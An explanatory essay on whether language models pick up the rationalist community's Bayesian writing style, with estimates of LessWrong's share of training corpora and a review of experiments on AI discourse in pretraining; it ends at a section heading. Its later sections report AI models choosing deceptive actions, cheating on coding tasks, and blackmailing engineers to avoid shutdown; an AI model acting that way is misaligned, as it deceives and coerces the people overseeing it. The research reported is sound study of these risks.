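# Do Language Models Inherit the Epistemic Style of Overrepresented Online Communities?

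## What the claim is and how it can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from a vast amount of human text, much of it from the web. Web writers are not a cross-section of humanity, and on some subjects a small group has written a great deal. On the possible dangers of advanced AI, that group is the rationalist community, the writers and readers around the forum LessWrong and related blogs. It overlaps with the field of AI safety and with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Rationalists have a recognisable writing style, and the claim is that language models now use it more often than the community's small share of human writing would suggest.

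Suppose a user asks an assistant whether advanced AI will turn out well for humanity. The assistant replies that it puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, having updated upward from a lower prior because of the past year's progress, and that the main danger is people losing control of AI systems. The user did not ask for a number, and the question did not call for a focus on loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, lists the use of AI as a weapon alongside loss of control, and a trade unionist or a historian might have begun with jobs or surveillance. This example shows what the claim would look like if it were true, but whether real assistants answer this way has to be measured.

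### Style, opinion and verbal tics

The imaginary reply contains an opinion (loss of control is the main danger) and a manner of holding it (a percentage, a prior, an update). Philosophers call this manner an epistemic style, which Flores (2021), in *Epistemic Styles*, defines as a way of interacting with evidence that expresses a unified set of "epistemic parameters". These are something like settings, such as how much contrary evidence a person needs before giving up a belief, or whose testimony they trust. If offered a package of 101 true beliefs and 100 false ones, some people would take it and others would rather learn nothing. Two people who both believe they will succeed can also meet the same setback and end up with different beliefs, because one needs far more evidence before losing confidence.

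The rationalist style is one of Flores's examples. It combines Bayesian reasoning, curiosity, a liking for statistics and wariness of personal testimony. Critics say it also involves too much trust in one's own judgement. Flores compares it with the style of Black feminists in the United States, who often treat lived experience as a test of credibility. Both are ways of weighing evidence, and people can adopt or drop either as the setting changes. Cardiff University's *In persuasion, ignore style at your peril* (2025) uses the rationalists to show that people can build a whole community around such a style.

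Epistemic style is easier to test if we define it narrowly, as the habits by which a writer shows what they believe, how strongly, and on what grounds. A broader definition might include how someone gathers evidence over a lifetime, which nobody can observe in a language model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a study of how models respond to expressions of belief, distinguishes four ways such expressions vary: form (a flat assertion or a hint), evidential basis, strength and register. A writer can change all four while keeping roughly the same opinion. For example, of two people who agree, one might say "I put loss of control at 70%" and the other "everyone I know in the labs is frightened of these things."

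People can also share a style but hold very different opinions. In the estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe that Axios collected, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both give percentages, but Amodei's is 10% to 25% and Yampolskiy's is 99.99%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, in the same list, has a firm opinion but expresses it as a comparison, calling catastrophe much less likely than nuclear holocaust.

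Verbal tics are different from epistemic style. If an assistant overuses "delve", an editor can delete the word without hiding how confident the writer is, whereas deleting "70%" removes that information. The distinction is not sharp. "Updating" comes from Bayesian reasoning, but it is a tic when used loosely to mean "changing my mind a little", and counting the word does not separate the two uses.

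### The forums and their habits

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, launched the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, according to the history on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and seeded it with about 700 essays already written for Overcoming Bias, now known as the Sequences. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander joined soon after and later drew a wide readership to his blog, Slate Star Codex. EA Forum's *Rationality community* names Yudkowsky and Alexander as the two heavy influences on the rationalist movement. The Alignment Forum, a site integrated with LessWrong, hosts more technical discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

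According to LessWrong's guide for new users, Yudkowsky founded the forum partly because he thought rationality would help people think about AI. The forum's style and its discussion of AI therefore developed together. This matters for any test, because when a model learns about AI risk from these forums, the same paragraphs contain both the opinions and the style.

The guide for newcomers says "We are very Bayesian" and recommends "a 1% chance or lower" over "extremely unlikely". Members like to bet on their beliefs, and they applaud people who admit mistakes. Moderators read every newcomer's first post and comment before it appears, and they favor newcomers who show that they understand probabilistic reasoning. The style is therefore partly a condition of entry, which presumably makes the forum's text more uniform than that of most websites.

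"Prior" and "update" come from Bayes' rule, a theorem about how a degree of belief should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby, on a LessWrong reference page, put it in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If they then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true, they multiply the odds by three and get 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%.

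How far evidence should shift a belief depends only on the ratio of its probability if the belief is true to its probability if the belief is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form*, a tutorial on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with medical tests. A test that catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy has a ratio of 3 to 1. A test that catches 60% and wrongly flags 20% has the same ratio, so a positive result from either should shift a doctor's belief by the same amount.

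The EA Forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* is an example of the habit. Just over a year earlier, its author had published a post with the same title but a figure of 3.38%. Converted to odds, the increase is about sixfold, which under Bayes' rule corresponds to evidence about six times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. But a writer can arrive at such a figure, or say "update", without doing this calculation. That is one reason to distinguish Bayesian vocabulary from Bayesian reasoning when examining what models write.

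The style also includes the "epistemic status", a short note at the start of many posts on how far to trust what follows. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, recommends that the note mention the author's possible biases, qualifications and effort, and who gave feedback. None of the thirteen examples it quotes, which range from "Pretty confident" to "Divine revelation", gives a probability for the author's main claim, though several give hours of work or years of experience. Searching model output only for percentages would miss this part of the style.

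P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is the community's term that outsiders know best. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it, in a sceptical LessWrong comment in May 2009. He asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that frightening the public was good marketing. The term reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn about AI. A survey of AI researchers that year found a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century.

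Some criticism of the term "p(doom)" comes from within the community that uses it. Isaac King's LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which opens with an epistemic status, objects that one person may mean death by AI within ten years and another may mean death at some point after superintelligence arrives, and that the two could have very different probabilities. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is making a wild guess.

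### How training could pass a style on

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Many developers end this stage with midtraining, a shorter run on selected, higher-quality text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It continues the opening of a skin-cream review as the reviewer would, and the opening of a LessWrong post as a LessWrong author would. In post-training, developers use demonstrations, ratings and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

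A base model can therefore write in almost any style if its corpus contains many examples of it. Its ability to write like a rationalist on request is expected and isn't evidence for the claim. The question is why an assistant would use that style when nobody has asked for it.

Post-training might create the habit outright, if raters like it, or it might select a habit the model had already learned from its training text. On one hypothesis, the persona selection model, developers reward certain traits and the language model fills in the rest of a character from the sort of writer who has those traits. If developers reward curiosity, care with evidence and a lack of dogma, the writers in the corpus who fit best may be rationalists. The forum text and the developers' choices would then both be causes, and the habit couldn't be attributed to just one of them.

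### Three links

The claim is a chain, and each link needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim first requires that the style be more common in models' answers than in ordinary educated writing on the same questions. Researchers can check this by comparing texts. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compares markers of doubt in model text with those in text by human experts and non-experts. However, *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) starts from the complaint that a model answers questions beyond its knowledge in the same fluent, unhedged register as questions it can handle. A writer shaped by LessWrong would express less confidence when answering the questions beyond their knowledge. If models do show the style, they may show it only on a few subjects, including AI.

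The claim also requires that the style come from these communities, which is harder to test because a model can resemble them without having learned from them. In 2014 Yudkowsky estimated that the Sequences were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that a determined reader could find elsewhere and 15% original material, a breakdown that LessWrong's guide repeats. If that is about right, a model could also have learned most of the Sequences' content from textbooks. Han observes in *Rat Traps*, a critical essay on rationalist blogs, that words such as "updating", "legibility" and "orthogonal" have spread throughout Silicon Valley, so a model could pick them up from company blogs whose authors never read LessWrong. Counts of training text can show how much there was to learn from, but experiments that add or remove some kind of text and then look for a change in the model would give stronger evidence.

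Effect is the link from models to people. The style must reach users and change what they think or how they express it. Only studies of users can show this, since a user may read "15%" and ignore it. The worry is that people will become less varied in what they think or how they express it. *Epistemic status* describes the mechanism, which it calls an information cascade. C believes something because A and B both do, but B believes it only because A does, so C mistakes one source for two. A thousand people who take an estimate from the same model are in C's position when they compare notes, because their estimates all come from one source.

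Some parts of the claim could be true even if others are false. For example, models might write like rationalists for reasons unrelated to rationalists, or they might have inherited the style from rationalists but have no effect on anyone's beliefs.

### Rival explanations

Other people state probabilities too. Weather forecasters announce a 30% chance of rain, doctors interpret test results with likelihood ratios, and actuaries and intelligence analysts work with explicit odds. A model trained on their writing could learn to attach numbers to beliefs without any forum posts. This alternative explains the use of percentages better than it explains "epistemic status" notes or P(doom), which appear in a much narrower range of writing.

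Developers may ask for the style. If a company's written guidelines call for its assistant to express calibrated uncertainty, that is enough to explain the assistant's percentages. But if members of the rationalist community shaped those guidelines, the style would still come from the community, through its members' work rather than its posts. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a primer with an openly hostile tone, describes rationalist workshops that steered participants towards jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

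Rewarding models for calibration could lead them to state numerical probabilities even if nobody prefers that style. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. *Truth for Believable AI* notes that researchers have taught models to state their confidence as a number. One standard way to reward calibration is to penalise the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A word such as "likely" can't be scored this way until someone converts it into a number. If statements of a certain kind are true 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is lowest when the stated probability p is exactly 0.7. Training against that penalty therefore pushes a model towards stating probabilities that match how often its statements are true.

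The most mundane alternative explanation is that the prompt elicits the style. A user who asks "what is your P(doom)?" has supplied the jargon and requested a number, so a percentage in reply is almost no evidence of the model's own habits. The same is true when researchers ask for a probability because it is easy to score. A fair test asks an open question, as in the imaginary exchange about whether AI will turn out well, and asks educated people the same question in the same words.

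## How much training text comes from these communities

The leading developers do not publish their training mixtures, so nobody outside the companies can say what share of the text behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini comes from LessWrong. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) complained in *What's In My Big Data?* that the makers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about their data's sources, size or contents. Companies that release downloadable models are not much more open. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found coarse descriptions at best of the training text behind the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released its first downloadable model, trained on 45 trillion tokens (words, pieces of words, or the equivalent for images and sound). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the model's data documentation.

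Researchers can count the text in open corpora, which academic groups and some companies have published. Most of these corpora come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Commercial developers use the archive too. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation report in which 64% of 47 language models had trained on at least one filtered version of the archive. The open corpora are therefore a reasonable guide to the web text available to everyone, but not to what a particular company did with it or added from elsewhere.

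### Counting sites

The best-known count covers C4, a corpus that Google made by cleaning a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. The Washington Post (2023) worked with the Allen Institute for AI to rank C4's sites by number of tokens. The top four were, in order, Google Patents, Wikipedia, the document library Scribd and the New York Times, and half of the top ten were news outlets. More than half a million personal blogs made up 3.8% of the categorized tokens. The article gives no rank for LessWrong, the EA Forum, Reddit or the technology discussion site Hacker News, and nobody seems to have published figures for those four since.

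Figures for other sites give a sense of scale. C4 holds about 154 billion tokens in 365 million documents, and Elazar and colleagues found that its most common source of pages, the New York Times, supplied less than 0.05% of them. Willison's *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart* reports that his well-known personal blog supplied far less, at 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the corpus, which ranked it 106,649th.

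Later counts show a similar pattern. Chou's *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset* counts, by site, the web pages that scored in the top tenth on a quality filter, separately for five groups of academic subjects. Wikipedia supplied between 0.33% of the pages (engineering) and 1.33% (miscellaneous subjects). The programming site Stack Overflow reached 2.4% in engineering, and Slashdot, an older technology forum, 0.39%. LessWrong, the EA Forum, Reddit and Hacker News do not appear in the printed lists.

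The lists run in descending order and stop at between 0.14% and 0.28%, so each of those four sites must fall below that level.

One complete copy of the LessWrong forum would make up roughly 0.0013% of FineWeb, a large open corpus of 15 trillion tokens. In May 2026 the forum held about 46,000 posts, averaging 1,324 words, and 906,000 comments, averaging 106 words. Together they contain about 157 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens.

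The true figure could be higher. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb removed near-duplicates only within each crawl snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl captured in ten snapshots can appear ten times. If every LessWrong page appeared ten times, the site's share would be about 0.013%. Counting by site also misses mirrors of LessWrong, the EA Forum, Scott Alexander's blogs and people who write in the same style on their own sites. Still, given these numbers, these communities are unlikely to make up a large share of a general corpus.

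### Before any filter runs

A site's share of a crawl differs from its share of the web. Common Crawl visits well-linked sites more often, which favours established forums over obscure ones. But its crawler tries not to overload servers and obeys robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists what crawlers may not fetch. Common Crawl warns on its statistics page that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented for these reasons.

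Owners of large sites use that file much more than owners of small ones. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of three open corpora, found restrictive instructions on 38.4% of the 100 largest sources and 3.4% of a random sample. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that honouring such requests removed 8% of tokens, and that the sites that lost most were mainly in news, science and health. An 8% loss raises each remaining site's share by only about 9%, so a site with 0.02% of the tokens would then have 0.022%. The loss could matter more on a subject where newspapers had supplied much of the competing text.

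### What quality filters prefer

Most of a raw web crawl is poor training material, so developers use automatic classifiers to choose what to keep. In an early example from 2020, OpenAI trained a filter for GPT-3 to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from text the company assumed to be good: Wikipedia, books, and pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit voters therefore helped set the standard for good writing in GPT-3's training data, mostly by upvoting links to mainstream news articles that other people had written.

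Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" subtracted 5.

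These preferences favor a typical LessWrong post for its length but count against it for its frequent use of "I think". Based on the figures for student articles, length would have the larger effect, but school newspapers are weak evidence about a forum for adults.

Newer filters try to measure educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection from FineWeb, researchers had Llama 3 rate sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model on those ratings to score the whole corpus. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this filter and two similar ones in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Depending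 on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejection to acceptance at the usual threshold of 3.

A filter can therefore select for style even when its designers meant to select for content. It isn't clear whether this favours rationalist writing. Wikipedia's impersonal style differs greatly from "epistemic status" notes and percentages given in the first person. But *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of text selected for FineWeb-Edu resembles one tuned for a standard academic exam for models, which favours science and technology, academic writing, and question-and-answer forums. Much of LessWrong is close to one of these categories.

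A single forum influenced DCLM-Baseline, another large open corpus, through the classifier used to filter it. Li and colleagues began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and ended with 3.8 trillion. Their simple classifier scores a page by its words and pairs of adjacent words, and it beat the more elaborate methods they tried. Its quality depended on carefully chosen examples of good text. According to Gohari and colleagues, who reused the classifier at IBM, those examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and replies, and from high-scoring posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things. Wettig and colleagues describe the examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

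So the filter for DCLM-Baseline favored pages worded like a chatbot's answer or a popular Reddit explanation. Posts from ExplainLikeImFive could have influenced the selection of the whole corpus even if they make up a negligible part of it. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small model trained on both corpora, describes DCLM as more conversational than FineWeb-Edu. A rationalist essay that patiently explains an idea might do well under such a filter, but none of these audits reports what fraction of LessWrong the filter keeps.

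Filters for harmful text also change a community's share of the training text by removing other people's writing. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary, which Google used for C4, had caught 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. In a smaller sample, human annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Essays on probability theory rarely contain the words on such lists, so their share rises slightly when the lists remove other text.

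### How filtering changes a share

The effect of a filter on one site depends on how much of the site it keeps compared with how much it keeps of everything else. Let s be the site's share of the raw text, k the fraction of the site that the filter keeps, and r the fraction it keeps of the rest. Then:

new share = (s × k) / (s × k + (1 − s) × r)

Suppose a site supplies 0.02% of the raw text, and the filter keeps 80% of the site's text but only 10% of everything else. Out of every million raw tokens, the filter keeps 160 of the site's 200 and 99,980 of the other 999,800. The site now supplies 160 of the remaining 100,140 tokens, or about 0.16%, which is eight times its original share.

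The site's numbers are invented, but the filter is realistically strict. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) report that the filtering behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM removes 90% of the data. The starting share is probably higher than LessWrong's, since ten complete copies of LessWrong would make up about 0.013% of FineWeb.

A site's odds after filtering are its raw odds times k/r, where k is the fraction of the site's text that the filter keeps and r is the fraction it keeps of everything else. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. Because k can't exceed 1, a filter that keeps a tenth of everything else can raise a small site's share at most about tenfold. If the filter kept all of a site that started at 0.02% of the corpus, the site would still make up only about 0.2%.

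### One subject at a time

A site that makes up a small share of the corpus can still supply a large share of its text on one subject. This second figure, the site's topical share, is probably more relevant to answers about AI risk. Suppose three quarters of the same imaginary site is about AI risk, and AI risk makes up 0.1% of the raw corpus. The site's text on AI risk is then 0.015% of the corpus, or 15% of the corpus's text on the subject.

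The 0.1% is an assumption, but some real subjects are about that size. *FineFineWeb*, which divides FineWeb into subject areas, puts 3.54 billion of 4,425 billion tokens, or 0.08%, in weapons science.

How a filter changes the 15% depends on how much it keeps of other writing about AI risk, such as newspaper articles, journal papers and government reports. It may keep more of this writing than of web pages in general, many of which are advertising or other low-quality text. If the filter again keeps 80% of the site, the results are as follows.

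| Fraction kept of other text on AI risk | Site's share of the remaining text on AI risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 80% | 15% |

The first row would mean that one site supplied most of the text a model learned from on the subject. The last row would mean that filtering had not changed the site's share of text on the subject, even though its share of the whole corpus had risen severalfold. A share between the two seems more likely, since quality filters usually favour journalism and academic papers.

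To measure the real topical share, researchers would need a reliable way to find text about AI risk in an open corpus and attribute it to a community rather than just a web address. The categories in existing audits are too coarse for this. Wettig and colleagues sort the web into 24 topics, one of which covers all of science and technology, including mathematics.

### Overrepresented compared with what?

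"Overrepresented" means nothing until someone names the baseline, and there are at least three that people might have in mind.

One way to judge overrepresentation is to compare a community's share of the text with its share of the world's population. About 22,000 accounts have ever commented on LessWrong, equal to roughly 0.0003% of the people alive today. A single copy of the forum makes up about 0.0013% of FineWeb, which is between four and five times that share. But most people publish little or nothing on the open web, so almost every active forum would be overrepresented by this measure. Writing is also concentrated within LessWrong, where five authors wrote nearly a tenth of the posts.

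Another baseline is all human writing, but nobody can measure that, and Common Crawl is no substitute. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who said the idea that it contains the entire web is "absolutely not true" and that it holds only a very small portion. Common Crawl also leaves out private letters, most books and nearly all speech.

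The third is writing on the same subject. If rationalists wrote 15% of everything on AI risk, a topical share of 15% is proportionate. A critic could still object that a few thousand people shouldn't have so much weight on a question that affects everyone, but better sampling of the existing text wouldn't answer that objection, because it concerns who has written about AI risk. If filtering raised the share from 15% to 59%, however, the developer's choices would be responsible for most of it.

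### Why tokens don't measure influence

Developers do not always train on each token equally often. According to *Paper Summary* (Bakshi, 2024), Common Crawl supplied 82% of the tokens in GPT-3's training data but only 60% of what the model saw in training. The other sources held 18% of the tokens and supplied the remaining 40%, so on average OpenAI used a token from them about three times as often. A company could do the same with a forum it considered well written, or save it for midtraining, and a count of the raw corpus would not show either decision.

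Equal amounts of training text can also have different effects. A model could learn more about how to answer a question on AI risk from a relatively small amount of argument about that question than from a hundred million tokens of product descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic stories of well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, changed a model's behaviour far more than removing existing AI discourse did.

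## Experiments that change the training text

The most direct way to test how a body of text affects a model is to train two models on data that differs only in that text and compare their behavior. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on the rationalist forums alone, but several teams have done it with AI discourse, the much wider body of writing about AI systems, including safety papers, news and science fiction.

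Most of this work tests a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment, a name that *Alignment Pretraining* takes from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. An AI system is misaligned, roughly, when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them. A model's training text contains many accounts of such systems. According to the hypothesis, the model learns from these accounts that AI assistants behave badly, and then behaves badly when a prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. Safety researchers wrote some of the accounts as warnings and discuss them at length on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so if the hypothesis is right, those warnings contribute to misalignment.

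### Removing and adding AI discourse

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text from the DCLM corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000, so the team could afford to change the text and start again.

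The researchers trained the baseline model on the original text. For a second model, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and documents that portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, negatively. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents, and the researchers replaced these by repeating other documents.

The remaining two models were trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of each model's training tokens. The AI system takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries.

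The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, a model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. It drew 2,671 of them, the "article" set, from sources such as blog posts, podcast interviews and the scenario *AI 2027*, and the synthetic documents cover the same situations. The other 1,503 come from textbook material. The team generated no documents for these, so they test whether an effect extends to situations that the added text did not describe.

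The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions and 40% of the textbook questions. Filtering AI discourse out of the training text lowered these rates to 31% and 22%. Extra misalignment text raised the rate on article questions to 51% but left the rate on textbook questions at 40%. Extra alignment text had the largest effect, lowering the rates to 9% and 6%.

The comparison between the unfiltered and the filtered model is the most useful for the question of inheritance, because it concerns text that people wrote. It suggests that ordinary AI discourse affects how a model acts when a prompt calls it an AI, but we can't tell from it whose discourse has this effect. The blocklist removed almost a tenth of the corpus, while LessWrong probably makes up between 0.0013% and 0.013% of a general web corpus, so nearly all the removed text must have come from elsewhere.

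The baseline is also hard to interpret, because a model that guesses will pick the misaligned action half the time, and the unfiltered model's 45% is close to that. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. This is the right method, but it pulls a model with that tendency towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% could therefore come from guessing or position bias rather than a greater tendency to choose misaligned actions. The 9% is too far from chance to be explained this way.

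In a side experiment, the team rewrote out-of-copyright fiction to include admirable AI characters, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than documents that matched the test's situations. The researchers think the match may be the main reason for the difference. Another possible reason is that many of the words in the stories are about plot and scenery.

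The researchers also gave the models a standard personality questionnaire, which covers traits such as openness and agreeableness. The scores hardly differed between the training mixes, so the text that cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% had very little effect on the models' general character. Epistemic style is more like general character than like choices in a particular kind of situation, so the study's large effects may not carry over to it.

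### What survives post-training

Because people use assistants rather than base models, the researchers post-trained all the models in the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also made versions in which the synthetic text appeared only in midtraining, or only in a final run of a billion tokens after midtraining. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training, when the prompt contained only instructions for answering.

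| Training text | Article questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 60% | 38% |
| Misalignment text in final run only | 74% | 46% | 68% | 39% |
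| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Alignment text in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 4% | 22% |
| Alignment text in final run only | 1% | 15% | 1% | 13% |

Post-training shrank the effect of ordinary AI discourse on the article questions from 14 percentage points to 4. But the gap depends on the prompt. When the researchers added "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41% of the time and the filtered model 31%. That fits the hypothesis, since those words should call up the expectations about AI.

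The third row is odd because the model that trained on extra misalignment text from the start ended up better behaved than the baseline, at 27% against 35%. *Alignment Pretraining* tentatively suggests that a model trained on many examples of a bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which gives post-training a clearer target. But when the same kind of text was added late, models behaved worse than the baseline even after post-training.

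Chance could also have contributed. The researchers trained one model per condition, so their error bars reflect only variation in prompt wording. The late-insertion models started from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint, but the model in the third row came from a separate pretraining run, which can differ from the baseline's for reasons unrelated to the added text.

Either way, this result weakens an assumption that is usually behind the inheritance claim. Adding more of some kind of text to pretraining does not reliably increase the matching behaviour in the finished assistant, and can reduce it.

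The study also includes a comparison with OLMo-3 7B, a public model of about the same size that was trained without the project's synthetic documents. OLMo-3 chose the misaligned action on 15% of the article questions. It is more capable than the team's own models, which were given most of its post-training but not its reinforcement learning. Other parts of a training pipeline can evidently affect how often a model chooses the misaligned action about as much as the added documents do.

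### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026 by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, tested the same synthetic documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a model that had completed ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of the alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misalignment documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

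On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the alignment version did best and the misalignment version did worst, as expected. The gaps between the three versions were smaller than in the original study, and all three behaved much better. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

They mostly disappeared in the more realistic tests. The researchers ran seven tests in a chat setting, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models had deceived the user. The alignment and misalignment versions scored about the same on five of the seven. The alignment version did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misalignment version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both versions scored at least as well as the one with no extra documents. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the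 three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misalignment, whatever outcome it describes, may make the subject more salient to the model and so help later training work better. The explanation for the odd result in the earlier study is similar, but in that study the benefit appeared only when misalignment text was present from the start, whereas OpenAI added its documents late.

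The two studies differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. OpenAI's model was far more capable and reasoned before it answered, while the earlier team's small models had to answer with a single letter. OpenAI inserted the text only late in training. Its post-training rewarded correct solutions and contained no safety examples, while the earlier team's included about 100,000 safety conversations. OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

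Only the small models show what happens when AI discourse is absent from the start, because all three of OpenAI's versions had already learned from the ordinary web. OpenAI's experiment is better evidence about whether text added late in training still affects a model after modern reasoning training, and in situations unlike those in the documents. For this kind of text, the effect mostly did not last or carry over to such situations.

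### Stories as a remedy

Anthropic had more success with different documents. In tests the year before, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training had mostly failed to address this behavior, rather than accidentally rewarding it, and that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

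The team then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave as it describes. The stories weren't about blackmail. With a large, well-made set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

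Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the original behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments support this explanation less strongly than they support the remedy, because good stories might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. Testing the cause would require removing the dark stories and retraining, and the closest experiment is the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic also blames science fiction, not the safety forums.

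It isn't clear why Anthropic's gains lasted when OpenAI's faded. The documents may be part of the reason. Anthropic's set out a whole character and the principles behind it, while OpenAI's described AI systems making one choice or another in particular situations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether such effects survive different kinds of post-training.

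These findings have encouraged proposals to filter most writing about dangerous AI, including safety research, out of pretraining text, to add large numbers of stories about trustworthy AI systems, or to do both. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding text worked better than filtering. Filtering slightly improved base models that had also been trained on the alignment documents, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training. Filtering also carries a risk, since a model that knows nothing about deception by AI systems may not recognise it. Tice and his co-authors still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

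Either proposal would change how much a model learns from the rationalist community. A broad filter would remove most of LessWrong's writing about AI, including the percentages and priors along with the arguments. Adding stories might have the opposite effect. The synthetic documents are based on questions that Claude wrote from safety texts, so even the reassuring ones are about deception, shutdown and the pursuit of power. The model learns from them that AI systems behave well in these situations, but also that these are the situations that matter. A developer could therefore give the community's concerns more weight while reversing its predictions.

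### Beliefs that spread beyond their text

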